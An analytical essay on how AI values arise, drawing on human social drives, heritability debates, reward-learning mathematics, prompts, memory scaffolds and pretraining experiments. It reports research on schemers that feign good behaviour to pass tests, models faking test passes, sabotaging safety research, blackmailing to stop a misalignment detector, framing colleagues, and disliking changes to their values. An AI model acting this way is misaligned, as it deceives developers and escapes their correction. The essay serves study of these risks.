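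Byrnes, who mostly uses the word "sociopath" in later writing, says in the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that sociopaths of the central type have very weak Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. Elsewhere he speculates that the underlying cause is unusually low physiological arousal, and distinguishes them from people with the same diagnosis whose problem is closer to an anger disorder. One reader of *Social drives 2* reported a strong wish to be liked and almost no concern for other people's distress. This is a single self-report with several possible explanations, so it cannot establish that the two drives are separate. If they are separate, training a machine to want approval would not also give it sympathy.

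Psychopathy is an imperfect model of a machine that pretends to be good. In a discussion of shard theory, one commenter doubted that anyone acts exactly like a kind person 99.9 per cent of the time and deceives others only when the stakes are highest. People who lack kind motives tend to give themselves away, even when they know that someone is judging their character. The commenter suggested that humans evolved among judges about as intelligent as themselves, and warned that a much more capable machine could fake everything more easily.

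Van Merwijk had remarked that once a machine wanted to follow a culture's norms, people would already have solved the value learning problem. Byrnes answered by distinguishing two motives that would look the same at first. One machine wants to follow London's cultural norms, whatever they are. Another wants to obey 500 rules, such as speaking English and not licking strangers, which happen to make up those norms as it understands them. If Londoners changed their customs, the first machine would have a reason to find out what had changed, while the second would keep obeying its list. Byrnes therefore preferred to say that building the first machine would be great progress but would not solve value learning, because people could leave the learning to the machine, though on either description the hard part is creating the motive.

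A person may not need to grow up in a culture to learn its content. Byrnes pointed out that an adult can learn Bedouin culture quite well by moving into it, and less well by reading about it and watching videos. A language model is most like the adult who reads about it, but that adult already has human social drives that can make them want to fit in.

### What twin studies measure

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest model assumes that both kinds of twins share their home environment to the same degree, and that the effects of genes and home add together. If *h*² is the share of variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences and *c*² is the share that goes with the shared home, the correlations between twins should be

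r(identical) = *h*² + *c*²

r(fraternal) = ½*h*² + *c*².

A trait's heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, or *h*² = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]. If scores on a kindness questionnaire correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, heritability is 0.40 and the shared home accounts for another 0.05 of the variation in scores. The other 0.55 covers everything that makes twins from the same home differ, including separate friends, accidents and measurement error.

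The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller collects many estimates of heritability in *The heritability of human values* (2022). A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million twin pairs found an average heritability of 0.49. Another, covering 134 studies, found about 0.40 for the five main personality traits, and estimates for political values are similar. Miller also lists violent crime, juvenile delinquency, empathy and attitudes towards dishonesty as heritable. He reports that the shared home explains little of the variation in many traits, and that its influence often declines with age. One study of prosocial behaviour from ages two to seven found that heritability rose while the effect of the shared home fell.

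Byrnes, in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), argues that these findings are compatible with people learning their values, because people inherit different reward functions and then learn from them. A child who enjoys defiance might get a small internal reward 3,000 times a day, each time for exactly the right defiant thought. Parents offer praise only a few times a day and cannot see what the child is thinking. They may reward a child who has misbehaved without getting caught, and the child may not enjoy the praise. Learning also continues into adulthood, as people try out different friends, jobs and places and settle into whatever suits their innate drives. Some effects of childhood do last, such as regional accents and certain phobias, and Byrnes excludes abuse and neglect from the claim that parenting has little long-term effect.

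Developers have an advantage over parents because they choose the reward and can apply it as often as they like. A defender of shard theory made this point in reply to a critic who objected that people develop cooperative values only because others of similar power hold them to account. But when developers reward only what a system does, they may strengthen a bad motive that happened to produce a good answer, just as parents may praise a child who has merely avoided getting caught.

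Culture may have large effects on values even when twin studies find that the shared home has small ones. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* pointed out that twin studies usually take place within one culture, and that culture affects the average. If a cultural change raised every twin's score by the same amount, the correlations would not change, and neither would the estimates of *h*² and *c*². Byrnes cites American opinion about gay marriage as an example of how much a culture can change within people's lifetimes.

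The heritability estimates are disputed. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, explains that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability. For example, if some genes made children aggressive only in harsh homes, a twin model would count the effect as genetic. Fuentes and Bird (2022) go further and deny that heritability measures the relative contributions of nature and nurture.

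Twin studies do not settle how much peers matter either. Friends that only one twin has contribute to the variation that genes and home do not explain, but so do accidents. Friends that both twins share count as part of the shared environment. The studies are much better evidence that ordinary differences between homes have little effect on adult personality than that children get their values from other children.

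### Is shard theory a blank slate?

Miller argues that shard theory revives the blank slate, the idea that a mind starts almost empty and acquires nearly all of its values from experience. Serious versions of this idea accept some innate rewards, such as babies' enjoyment of sugar. Miller objects that Turner and Pope allow for only a few simple innate rewards and leave everything else to learning. He thinks this conflicts with the heritability of abstract political and religious values, genetic influences that emerge at puberty or parenthood, and evidence that genes affect structure throughout the cortex.

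Miller also rejects one of Turner and Pope's main arguments, that the genome cannot directly wire in a fear of death because the concept of death is learned and will not appear at a predictable place in the brain. He answers that genes do not need access to the finished brain, just as they do not need access to a finished heart to build one. They only need to guide development so that it reliably produces an animal that avoids danger. Difficulty imagining how genes do this is not evidence that they cannot.

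Defenders of shard theory replied that "randomly initialised" referred to the fine wiring of the brain. The human genome has about three billion base pairs and can hold about six billion bits, at two bits per pair. A common estimate gives the brain around 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full wiring plan would need more than 10,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Genes can still affect how brain regions connect, how they learn and which experiences are rewarding, so political attitudes can be heritable without any inherited circuit for a political party. Genes may also influence behaviour less directly, through the body. One defender remarked that playing basketball seems heritable, perhaps mostly because height is. A reader of Byrnes suggested that people who inherit a small, weak body might learn to be more fearful because more things can hurt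 them.

Turner made his claim more precise in the discussion. He still denied that the genome could specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone thinks about death, but he accepted that evolution can select genes that tend to make minds care more about their own group. Miller concluded that they largely agreed, though he remained wary of strong claims about what evolution cannot do.

The reply answers the charge that heritability refutes shard theory. It does not establish that the innate rewards are few or simple, and that question matters more for machines. If a liking for sugar and smiles is enough to produce kindness, developers might be able to imitate the process fairly easily. They would have much more to copy if kindness depends on dozens of drives, some of which change as the body matures, as Byrnes says the sex drive does.

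### Imitation without the drives

A language model, like a child, learns from the cultural record, and it is trained on far more of it than any person could read. Human writing includes rules, moral arguments and many descriptions of how people feel when they are ashamed, betrayed or forgiven. But the model has no childhood in which it depends on others for food and comfort, no peers of roughly equal strength who can refuse to play with it, and no body that can be hungry or hurt.

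Copying human drives into a machine might not make up for these differences. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that these drives have always operated in a human body and a human culture, and at human speed. He is particularly unsure whether honesty depends on some chance of getting caught, a question he went back and forth on for a long time. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A machine much more intelligent than the people around it could tell lies that had no realistic chance of being exposed, so this thought would never arise. But people also care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character into admiring them. This kind of pride might therefore persist even when nobody is watching.

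Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Southern California suggest AI may need a sense of personal vulnerability, which would give it concerns closer to those of a being with a body. Vulnerability gives people a reason to care about how others treat them, but also a reason to protect themselves at others' expense. A machine with a sense of vulnerability but no sympathy could be more dangerous than one with neither.

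Imitation might make it unnecessary to build drives into a model. Byrnes considers present language models basically fine, and attributes this mostly to their imitation of human data. He thinks people imitate differently. A child copies an admired friend because doing so is rewarding, so the motive comes before the copying. Pretraining needs no such motive, so a model can learn to produce what a kind person would write without having whatever made that person kind.

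Imitating considerate behavior may be enough for many purposes. An assistant that leaves a family's letters unopened because it has thoroughly learned to act as a considerate person would is as useful to the family as one with its own drive to do so. A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) asked whether a system could also learn, by imitation, the process by which people invent things, and acquire the effects of their social instincts along with it. If so, developers would not have to work out how those instincts operate in the brain.

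The absence of drives could matter more in situations that human writing barely covers, or when later training rewards a different kind of conduct. Someone who betrays a friend will usually feel bad about it, whatever they have read, and that feeling can correct them again and again. Pretraining corrects a model's predictions, and stops correcting them when it ends. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be systematically different from current language models, even if it comes out of research on them, and he regards their behaviour as no evidence either way about how it would act. That is hard to accept in full if developers build the more capable system by training a current model further, because that training would start from what the model learned by imitation, which might or might not survive.

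## Whether reward, prompts or scaffolds explain which values are acquired

After pretraining, a language model can write like a kind person or like many other sorts of people. Developers then reward some of its answers, give it instructions, and connect it to tools and a memory, but only the rewards change its weights. If a household assistant built this way doesn't open the family's letters, any of the three might seem to be the reason.

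### What a reward does to a network

Many ways of training a language model by reinforcement are versions of the policy gradient. After the model gives response *a* in situation *s*, the algorithm changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of that response, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make it more likely. *R* is the reward, *b* is the average reward for this kind of task, and α sets the size of the step. A response becomes more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below.

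Suppose the assistant earns 1 for leaving a letter shut and 0 for opening it, and leaves letters shut 60 per cent of the time. Its average reward is then 0.6. Suppose a single weight controls the choice and equals the log-odds of leaving the letter shut, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When the assistant leaves a letter shut, its reward is 0.4 above average, and the gradient for this weight is 1 minus the probability, or 0.4. If α is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016, and the chance of leaving the next letter shut rises from 60 to 60.4 per cent. Real training makes changes like this to billions of weights at once.

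In this formula, *R* only affects the size and direction of the step. The network need not receive it as an input or represent it. Turner builds on this fact to argue that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the behaviour, and that the system need not acquire reward itself as a goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward to finishing the task when it can have only one.

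Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is mostly processing information about rubbish, bins and the movements of its arm, so pressing the button strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself. Turner doubts that it would, because it has never earned a reward by choosing a plan for the sake of getting the button pressed. A robot that cares about tidying could also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead, and that it would then leave the rubbish on the floor.

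Turner disputes the common objection that training must produce an agent that wants reward because it keeps whatever earns the most reward. He argues that training equally favours everything that goes along with reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then wanting the goal, wanting red things and wanting reward all do equally well. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had been trained in this kind of situation. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume that it explores every option sufficiently. A robot could not do this in practice, because trying everything even once would soon destroy it.

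Turner made this argument in 2022 about agents that began training with no ideas about reward. A language model has read about exams, employers and reinforcement learning, so from the start of post-training it may be thinking about what the grader would like. If so, reward will also strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since acknowledged that he had not understood this, and that training on human ratings may well reinforce such thoughts. His account of the mechanism still holds, but it gives less reason to expect that a language model will not become a reward optimiser.

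### Equal rewards and unequal starts

In Barzdukas and colleagues' equation, the starting shares decided between two policies that earned the same reward. The replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population, is a simpler way to see what happens when one of them earns slightly more. Suppose pretraining leaves a model with two tendencies, "help the user" and "please the grader", and that the first has nine times as much influence as the second. A tendency with share *w*ᵢ and average reward *r*ᵢ changes at the rate

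d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *r̄* is the average over the whole mixture. For two tendencies, it follows that

d/d*t* ln(*w*help / *w*please) = *r*help − *r*please.

If the grader can always recognise real help, both tendencies earn the same reward, so the right-hand side is zero and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however long training lasts. Reward would then explain why the model stopped being rude or useless, but pretraining would explain why it helped for the user's sake rather than the grader's.

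Now suppose the grader is slightly flawed. In two episodes out of 100, it gives 1 to an answer that merely impresses it and 0 to the helpful answer. Pleasing the grader then earns 0.02 more per episode on average. The log-odds in favour of helping start at ln 9, or 2.20, and fall by 0.02 per unit of training, so the two tendencies are level after about 110 units. After 220 units, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of pleasing the grader. If the developers repair the grader after 50 units, the odds stay at about 3.3 to 1 in favour of helping.

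Even if "please the grader" began at odds of one to a million, it would reach even odds after about 690 units, only six times as long. But this assumes that the tendency sometimes affects what the model does, because a model that never tries an answer that exploits the flaw never earns the extra 0.02.

The time also depends on the form of the update. In the version that Barzdukas and colleagues used for their mixture of characters, a tendency with a small share gains influence more slowly because it produces few of the responses that the algorithm learns from. The same 0.02 would then need about 330 units to make the odds even. A unit combines the number of episodes with the size of each step, so these figures can't be converted into days of training. They show that a small, constant flaw in the reward can eventually outweigh a good start, but how long this takes depends on details outside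 the argument.

### How selection could favour reward-seeking

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) accept that reward works by strengthening computations, but still take reward-seeking seriously as a possible motive. They define a cognitive pattern as any computation inside a model that influences the model's actions. Training selects a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it causes increases the pattern's influence. They would therefore predict a model's motives by combining how well each motive does under selection with how likely it was to form, much as Bayes's rule combines evidence with a prior.

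Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants to write good code will do well, but it loses reward whenever a test is wrong or the reward model prefers something worse. Three kinds of motive lose nothing:

- The agent wants reward itself, or something close to it in the chain of causes that keeps a motive influential.
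- The agent wants something that it can get only after training, such as a great many paperclips in the long run, and behaves well so that developers will deploy it. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a schemer.
- The agent has a patchwork of motives that together earn full reward, for instance wanting to pass tests where there are tests and to impress where there is a rater.

Whenever the reward is flawed, the motive the developers intended earns less than the maximum reward. The model may still acquire that motive, since training may stop well before removing every motive that earns slightly less than the maximum.

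A patchwork would be the least alarming of the three if it behaved in use much as it had in training. The argument against expecting one is that it gives no guidance on a new kind of task, while an agent that wants reward can work out how to earn it. Each unfamiliar task therefore shifts some influence to the more general motive. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which models trained on harmless examples of cheating found new ways to cheat in new settings. This fits the argument, though a habit of looking for loopholes could carry over without any desire for reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also acknowledge that developers may use so few kinds of reward that a separate motive for each is enough.

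Mallen and Shlegeris don't predict that current models will turn out to be pure reward-seekers. Pretraining still strongly affects how models behave after reinforcement learning, and many models probably finish training without having tried some of the cheats that would have earned reward. Developers also test models before releasing them. In what the two call an honest test, developers credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the motive out of it. A schemer would have reason to refuse, so developers who relied on this test might remove the reward-seekers and keep the schemers.

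Flawed reward can also change a model's beliefs without changing its motive. Suppose a coding model wants to help its developers but loses reward whenever it declines to fake a pass on a faulty test. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training might teach it that its developers want the pass faked. It would then cheat as a reward-seeker would. But it should stop if the developers convinced it that they didn't want this, whereas a reward-seeker would stop only if cheating no longer earned reward.

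The two models behave identically in ordinary training, so researchers need another way to tell them apart. Apollo Research, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), proposes training a model on invented documents that change what it believes the grader rewards. A model that wants the grader's approval should change its behaviour to match, unlike one that wants to do the task properly. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, adds that the selection model leaves out the important effect of a system's own reflection on its motives. A capable agent might reason its way to different aims, as people sometimes do, and no calculation based on past rewards would predict which ones.

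Turner and his critics therefore agree about most of the mechanism. They disagree about how much selection a model will undergo, how varied its tasks will be, and how many thoughts about reward it acquires in pretraining. With a grader as flawed as the one above, the results would support Turner's expectations after 50 units of training and his critics' after 500.

### The same reward, with and without permission

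The best experimental evidence that reward alone does not determine a model's values comes from work on reward hacking, or getting high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging safety research. The unrelated misbehavior did not appear when the researchers told the models in a training prompt that cheating was acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both findings in an environment that other researchers can use.

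The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could earn reward by exploiting weaknesses in how the environment ran the tests, and its instructions included hints about these weaknesses. In one set of five runs, the instructions did not excuse the cheating. In another set, the researchers told the model, in an added prompt, that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting. As a control, they trained models in a version of the environment with the weaknesses removed.

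The measure of wider conduct was the average of ten scores. Eight came from an AI auditor that put each model through 101 scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour. The ninth came from a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In the last test, the model worked as a trading assistant that would gain more influence if a human colleague broke the rules, and it could frame a colleague for doing so.

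Models that learned to cheat without permission became clearly worse on this average, scoring between 0.25 and 0.36 in separate runs. Models that learned to cheat with permission had lower, better scores, about the same as those of models that never learned to cheat. So two models could earn reward through the same cheats on the same problems but differ in whether they were willing to deceive and harm people elsewhere. If reward alone determined a model's values, adding one sentence that permits cheating should not have made this difference.

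One explanation builds on Turner's idea that reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour. When nobody has allowed cheating, a model that cheats may be drawing on a general willingness to break rules, which reward then strengthens. When the prompt allows cheating, the same action can come from a willingness to follow the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) sketches a related mathematical model, in which an instruction works better the more strongly it already brings out the unwanted behaviour. Training then has less to add. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of cases without a prompt and in 80 per cent when a prompt allows it, and that reward pushes both figures to 100. Training adds 90 points without the prompt and 20 with it. If half of any increase carries over to situations without the prompt, the model ends up 45 points worse after training without the prompt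 and 10 points worse after training with it.

The effect may not be general. Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment, and they note that another group that also tried to replicate the original result found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

They also tested whether a model could learn in advance that cheating was acceptable, so that nobody would need to tell it this during reward training. They trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, as it defended this view in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat for reward, its wider conduct was worse than that of models that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The p-value for this difference, 0.008,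 was the lowest possible with so few runs.

The documents could still influence what the model learned from reward when they did not contradict what it had already learned. In a separate test, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, the model that had been trained on these documents began to answer ethical questions in this way, while the original model did not. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already tied cheating to generally bad character, and that their documents were too few to undo this association. They acknowledge that far more text, or better chosen text, might have done so. The result is also a warning for Apollo Research's method, which relies on documents to change what a model believes about its grader. A model might repeat the new belief convincingly while the associations that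 steer its behavior remain largely unchanged.

### What a prompt can bring out

A prompt can change an assistant's conduct faster than any training. The same assistant becomes strict when told to act as a strict librarian and indulgent when told to act as an indulgent grandmother, so its values can seem to be in the prompt.

The same prompt does different things to different networks. Given the sentence "Respect this family's privacy", a network with random weights will produce gibberish. A model fresh from pretraining may treat the sentence as the opening of a short story and continue it. An assistant after post-training will probably leave the letters alone. Because the prompt is the same each time, it can't explain the difference. A prompt works only through dispositions already in the weights, so it selects among the values a model can act on. Anthropic's persona selection model describes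 characters in much the same way.

Prompts can fail to bring out a trait when the underlying disposition is missing or hard to reach. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to prompt a model into traits such as giving bad medical advice, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The most effective of ten rewordings told it to play a villainous and wicked advisor. A disposition can also be present but hidden until a prompt brings it out. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model to write insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts, but broad misbehaviour was relatively easy to produce with a prompt that simply said it was evil. Even a harmless instruction to write secure code produced some misbehaviour.

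This result means that a model that cheated with permission and then behaves well may still misbehave when given the right cue. A developer who tested it only with ordinary prompts would not discover this.

Prompts more plausibly explain values when they supply something that no training text contained. Suppose the family writes that nobody may open a letter from the travel agent before Thursday, because it would spoil a birthday surprise. The assistant then follows a rule that came entirely from the prompt. A defender of the dispositional argument can reply that the assistant was already disposed to keep a family's secrets, and that the prompt only told it which secret to keep. That seems right for a birthday surprise, but it is less convincing for a long document that sets out an unfamiliar moral code, because the document would contain most of what an observer needs to predict the assistant's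 choices. Whether the assistant keeps to the code under pressure still depends on its weights.

In the permission experiments, however, the prompt was present during training, so it affected what the model learned and continued to influence the model's conduct after it was removed. A prompt that an assistant reads only after training can't have this lasting effect.

### How far measured values move with the wording

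If prompts select among values in the weights, some of a model's preferences should stay fairly steady when a prompt is reworded in unimportant ways, but change when the prompt names a different character. Two 2025 studies relevant to this prediction seem at first to contradict each other.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair, a model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the question many times in both orders. They then fitted a utility function, in which each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

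P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. On open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, and with typing errors, different phrasings and different option labels. The rankings stayed highly correlated.

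Naming a character had much larger effects. When the researchers told a Llama model that it was a particular American politician, its preferences as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its preferences as Donald Trump. The dispositional argument predicts this pattern, since one line of text brought out a different and orderly set of preferences without changing the weights. These correlations only compare the simulations with one another, so they cannot show whether any of them matched the real politician.

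Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the answers were listed from strongest agreement to strongest disagreement or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an answer. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

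They also tried to make the models answer as people in a particular country would. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. A prompt optimised by a program, using half of the questions and the real human answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94, so people from another country would still, on average, have been a better guide. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a different failure, in which models gave many countries similar values near the middle of the scale. Either finding implies that a prompt naming a culture does not reliably elicit that culture's values from a model.

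Part of the disagreement about stability comes from method. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which cancels out a habit of choosing whatever comes first, while Khan and colleagues measured the effect of order separately. The questions also differed. A model can rank curing a disease above receiving a kayak under any wording, yet still switch between "agree" and "strongly agree" on a survey. Correlations over 500 very different outcomes mostly reflect the large gaps between them, so they can stay high even when the results of close comparisons change.

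The two groups disagree about one result. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and described such preferences as deeply ingrained. Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o similar choices between the lives of people in 11 countries, but added a "no preference" option, which it chose every time. When they removed that option, unequal preferences returned.

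The ratio of ten may also sound more extreme than the choices behind it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form U(N) = *a* ln N + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. A modest preference can therefore produce a large ratio when *a* is small, meaning that the model's answers are not very sensitive to the number of lives. If *a* is 0.2 and Δ*b* is 0.46, the rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. But if the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, the model would choose lives in the favoured country over an equal number in the other only 68 per cent of the time.

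Khan and colleagues' neutral answer doesn't settle the matter either. Mazeika and colleagues found that an indifferent model often picks the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns that pattern into an even split, so indifference between countries should not have produced a preference for some of them. A person with a slight prejudice might also choose "no preference" when it was available and reveal the prejudice when it was not. But a developer who wants to know how an assistant will act in a hospital cares about situations in which it can treat patients equally, and the neutral answers may be a better guide to those. Both studies mostly record models' stated choices, and neither tested whether a model would give something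 up to act on a preference.

### Two meanings of "scaffold"

Bostrom used the term "motivational scaffolding" for a way of giving an AI its goals in stages, rather than for the software around a model. In his proposal, developers give an immature AI a simple interim goal that they know how to write down. While pursuing this goal, the AI becomes more capable and forms concepts that its developers could not have written themselves. The developers then replace the interim goal with a better one that uses those concepts.

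The household assistant might start with an interim goal, such as obeying a short list of commands and staying in the kitchen. Once it understood privacy and kindness, its makers would replace that goal with treating the family well. Like Barnett's argument, this plan is attractive because the machine's own understanding supplies what nobody could specify. But it works only if the machine accepts the new goal. A capable agent with almost any goal can predict that it will achieve less of that goal if someone gives it a different one, and Armstrong's work on agents that acquire new values began from this worry.

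Mazeika and colleagues have indirect evidence on whether models resist changes to their values. They described to each model futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much it liked those futures. Larger models disliked them more when the reversal concerned something they valued strongly. The researchers stress that this does not show present models actively resisting change. Post-training also replaces some of a model's behavior while the model has little opportunity to object. Developers therefore already do something like what Bostrom proposed, although they never wrote down the first goal.

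### Values kept in notes and memory

Software scaffolds may explain even less than prompts, because the model still makes every judgement. Mazeika and colleagues also placed their questions after logs of software engineering, to test whether a long working session would shift a model's preferences. The model's rankings hardly moved. But the logs had nothing to do with values, and the model had not written them for its own later use.

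The case for scaffolds is much stronger when an agent has written goals and a lasting memory. Suppose the assistant keeps a file of notes that it reads every morning and adds to every evening. On any given day there is a 1 per cent chance that it opens a letter to save time, finds that this worked, and writes "opening post speeds up errands", a note it then follows every day. The chance that the file contains the note passes 50 per cent after about ten weeks and reaches 97 per cent after a year, without any change to the weights. After that year, a tester who examined the model with an empty file would see it open letters on one day in 100, but the family's assistant would almost certainly be opening their letters every day.

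The family could find out where the habit is stored by replacing the model with one from another company and keeping the file. If the new assistant also opens the letters, the habit belongs to the system as a whole. If the new model instead reads the note, objects that the letters are private and deletes the note, the habit also depended on the old model's weights. Many real cases would probably fall in between, because models differ in how readily they follow notes in their own memory.

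Mallen and Shlegeris describe a larger version of this process. Every running copy of a model might read from and write to one shared memory, so that a note written by one copy affects all of them. Notes that lead to their own copying would spread, much as ideas spread in a human culture, and this would resemble training less. They suggest that pressures of this kind help explain why Grok, xAI's chatbot, adopted a persona called MechaHitler. They also mention a worry that long-term motives would spread especially well, since an agent with them has the most reason to influence what later copies will want. They consider current discussion of these processes quite speculative, and have no measurements of how quickly the processes work.

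The dispositional argument applies to notes as well as prompts, since a note only affects a network that is disposed to follow it. But an agent with lasting memory writes its own prompts. The effects of small dispositions that would hardly matter in one conversation can then accumulate into stable behavior, which tests of the model without its notes will miss. Deleting a bad note is far easier than retraining a network, but it leaves the model's disposition to write the note unchanged, so the model will probably write it again.

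## Experiments on where a language model's values come from

When two tendencies earn the same reward, the one that was stronger before training usually remains stronger. To find out why one tendency starts out stronger, researchers change one stage of a model's training, keep the rest the same and compare the results. Most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones. They also measure answers to questions or behavior in invented scenarios, which may not reflect values the model holds.

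### Text about AI in pretraining

People have written a great deal about AI, from novels about murderous computers to technical papers on machines that deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on such text comes to act like the machines described in it.

The researchers pretrained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same kind of text after a filter had removed most of the material about AI, roughly 9 per cent of the data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training data. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved badly when the stakes were high, and the other's described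 AI systems that behaved well. The documents were written as news stories, lecture transcripts, research papers or science fiction, and they included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misaligned action always offers something that would help with many different goals, such as survival or resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions, which came from articles. No documents matched the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

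| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. Tice and colleagues wrote them to match the article questions, so the fall from 45 to 9 per cent partly shows how well the model learned what the documents covered. The fall on the textbook questions is better evidence of a general change, although those questions have the same format and cover the same kinds of danger.

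The bad examples had a much smaller effect. A model that guessed would score 50 per cent, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to guessing. The textbook score did not change. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on stories of bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target a bad behaviour if the model has already seen it often.

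This comparison probably overstates how much pretraining matters. The safety examples in post-training mainly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests from users, whereas the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might have closed more of the gap. The models were also not trained with reinforcement learning, which commercial developers now use heavily.

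The documents also worked when they were added late. A model that got them only in the last 1 per cent of its training before post-training finished at 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that got about ten times as many, spread over the whole of pretraining. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by between 2 and 4 percentage points.

Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance. They also found that the good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, the general misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

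A model fresh from pretraining answers these questions by predicting what an AI assistant would do. Its choices therefore show how it predicts an assistant would behave, and it can predict good behavior without tending to behave well itself. These predictions matter much more if post-training turns the model into the assistant it predicts.

### The assistant as a character

According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Under this theory, each post-training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

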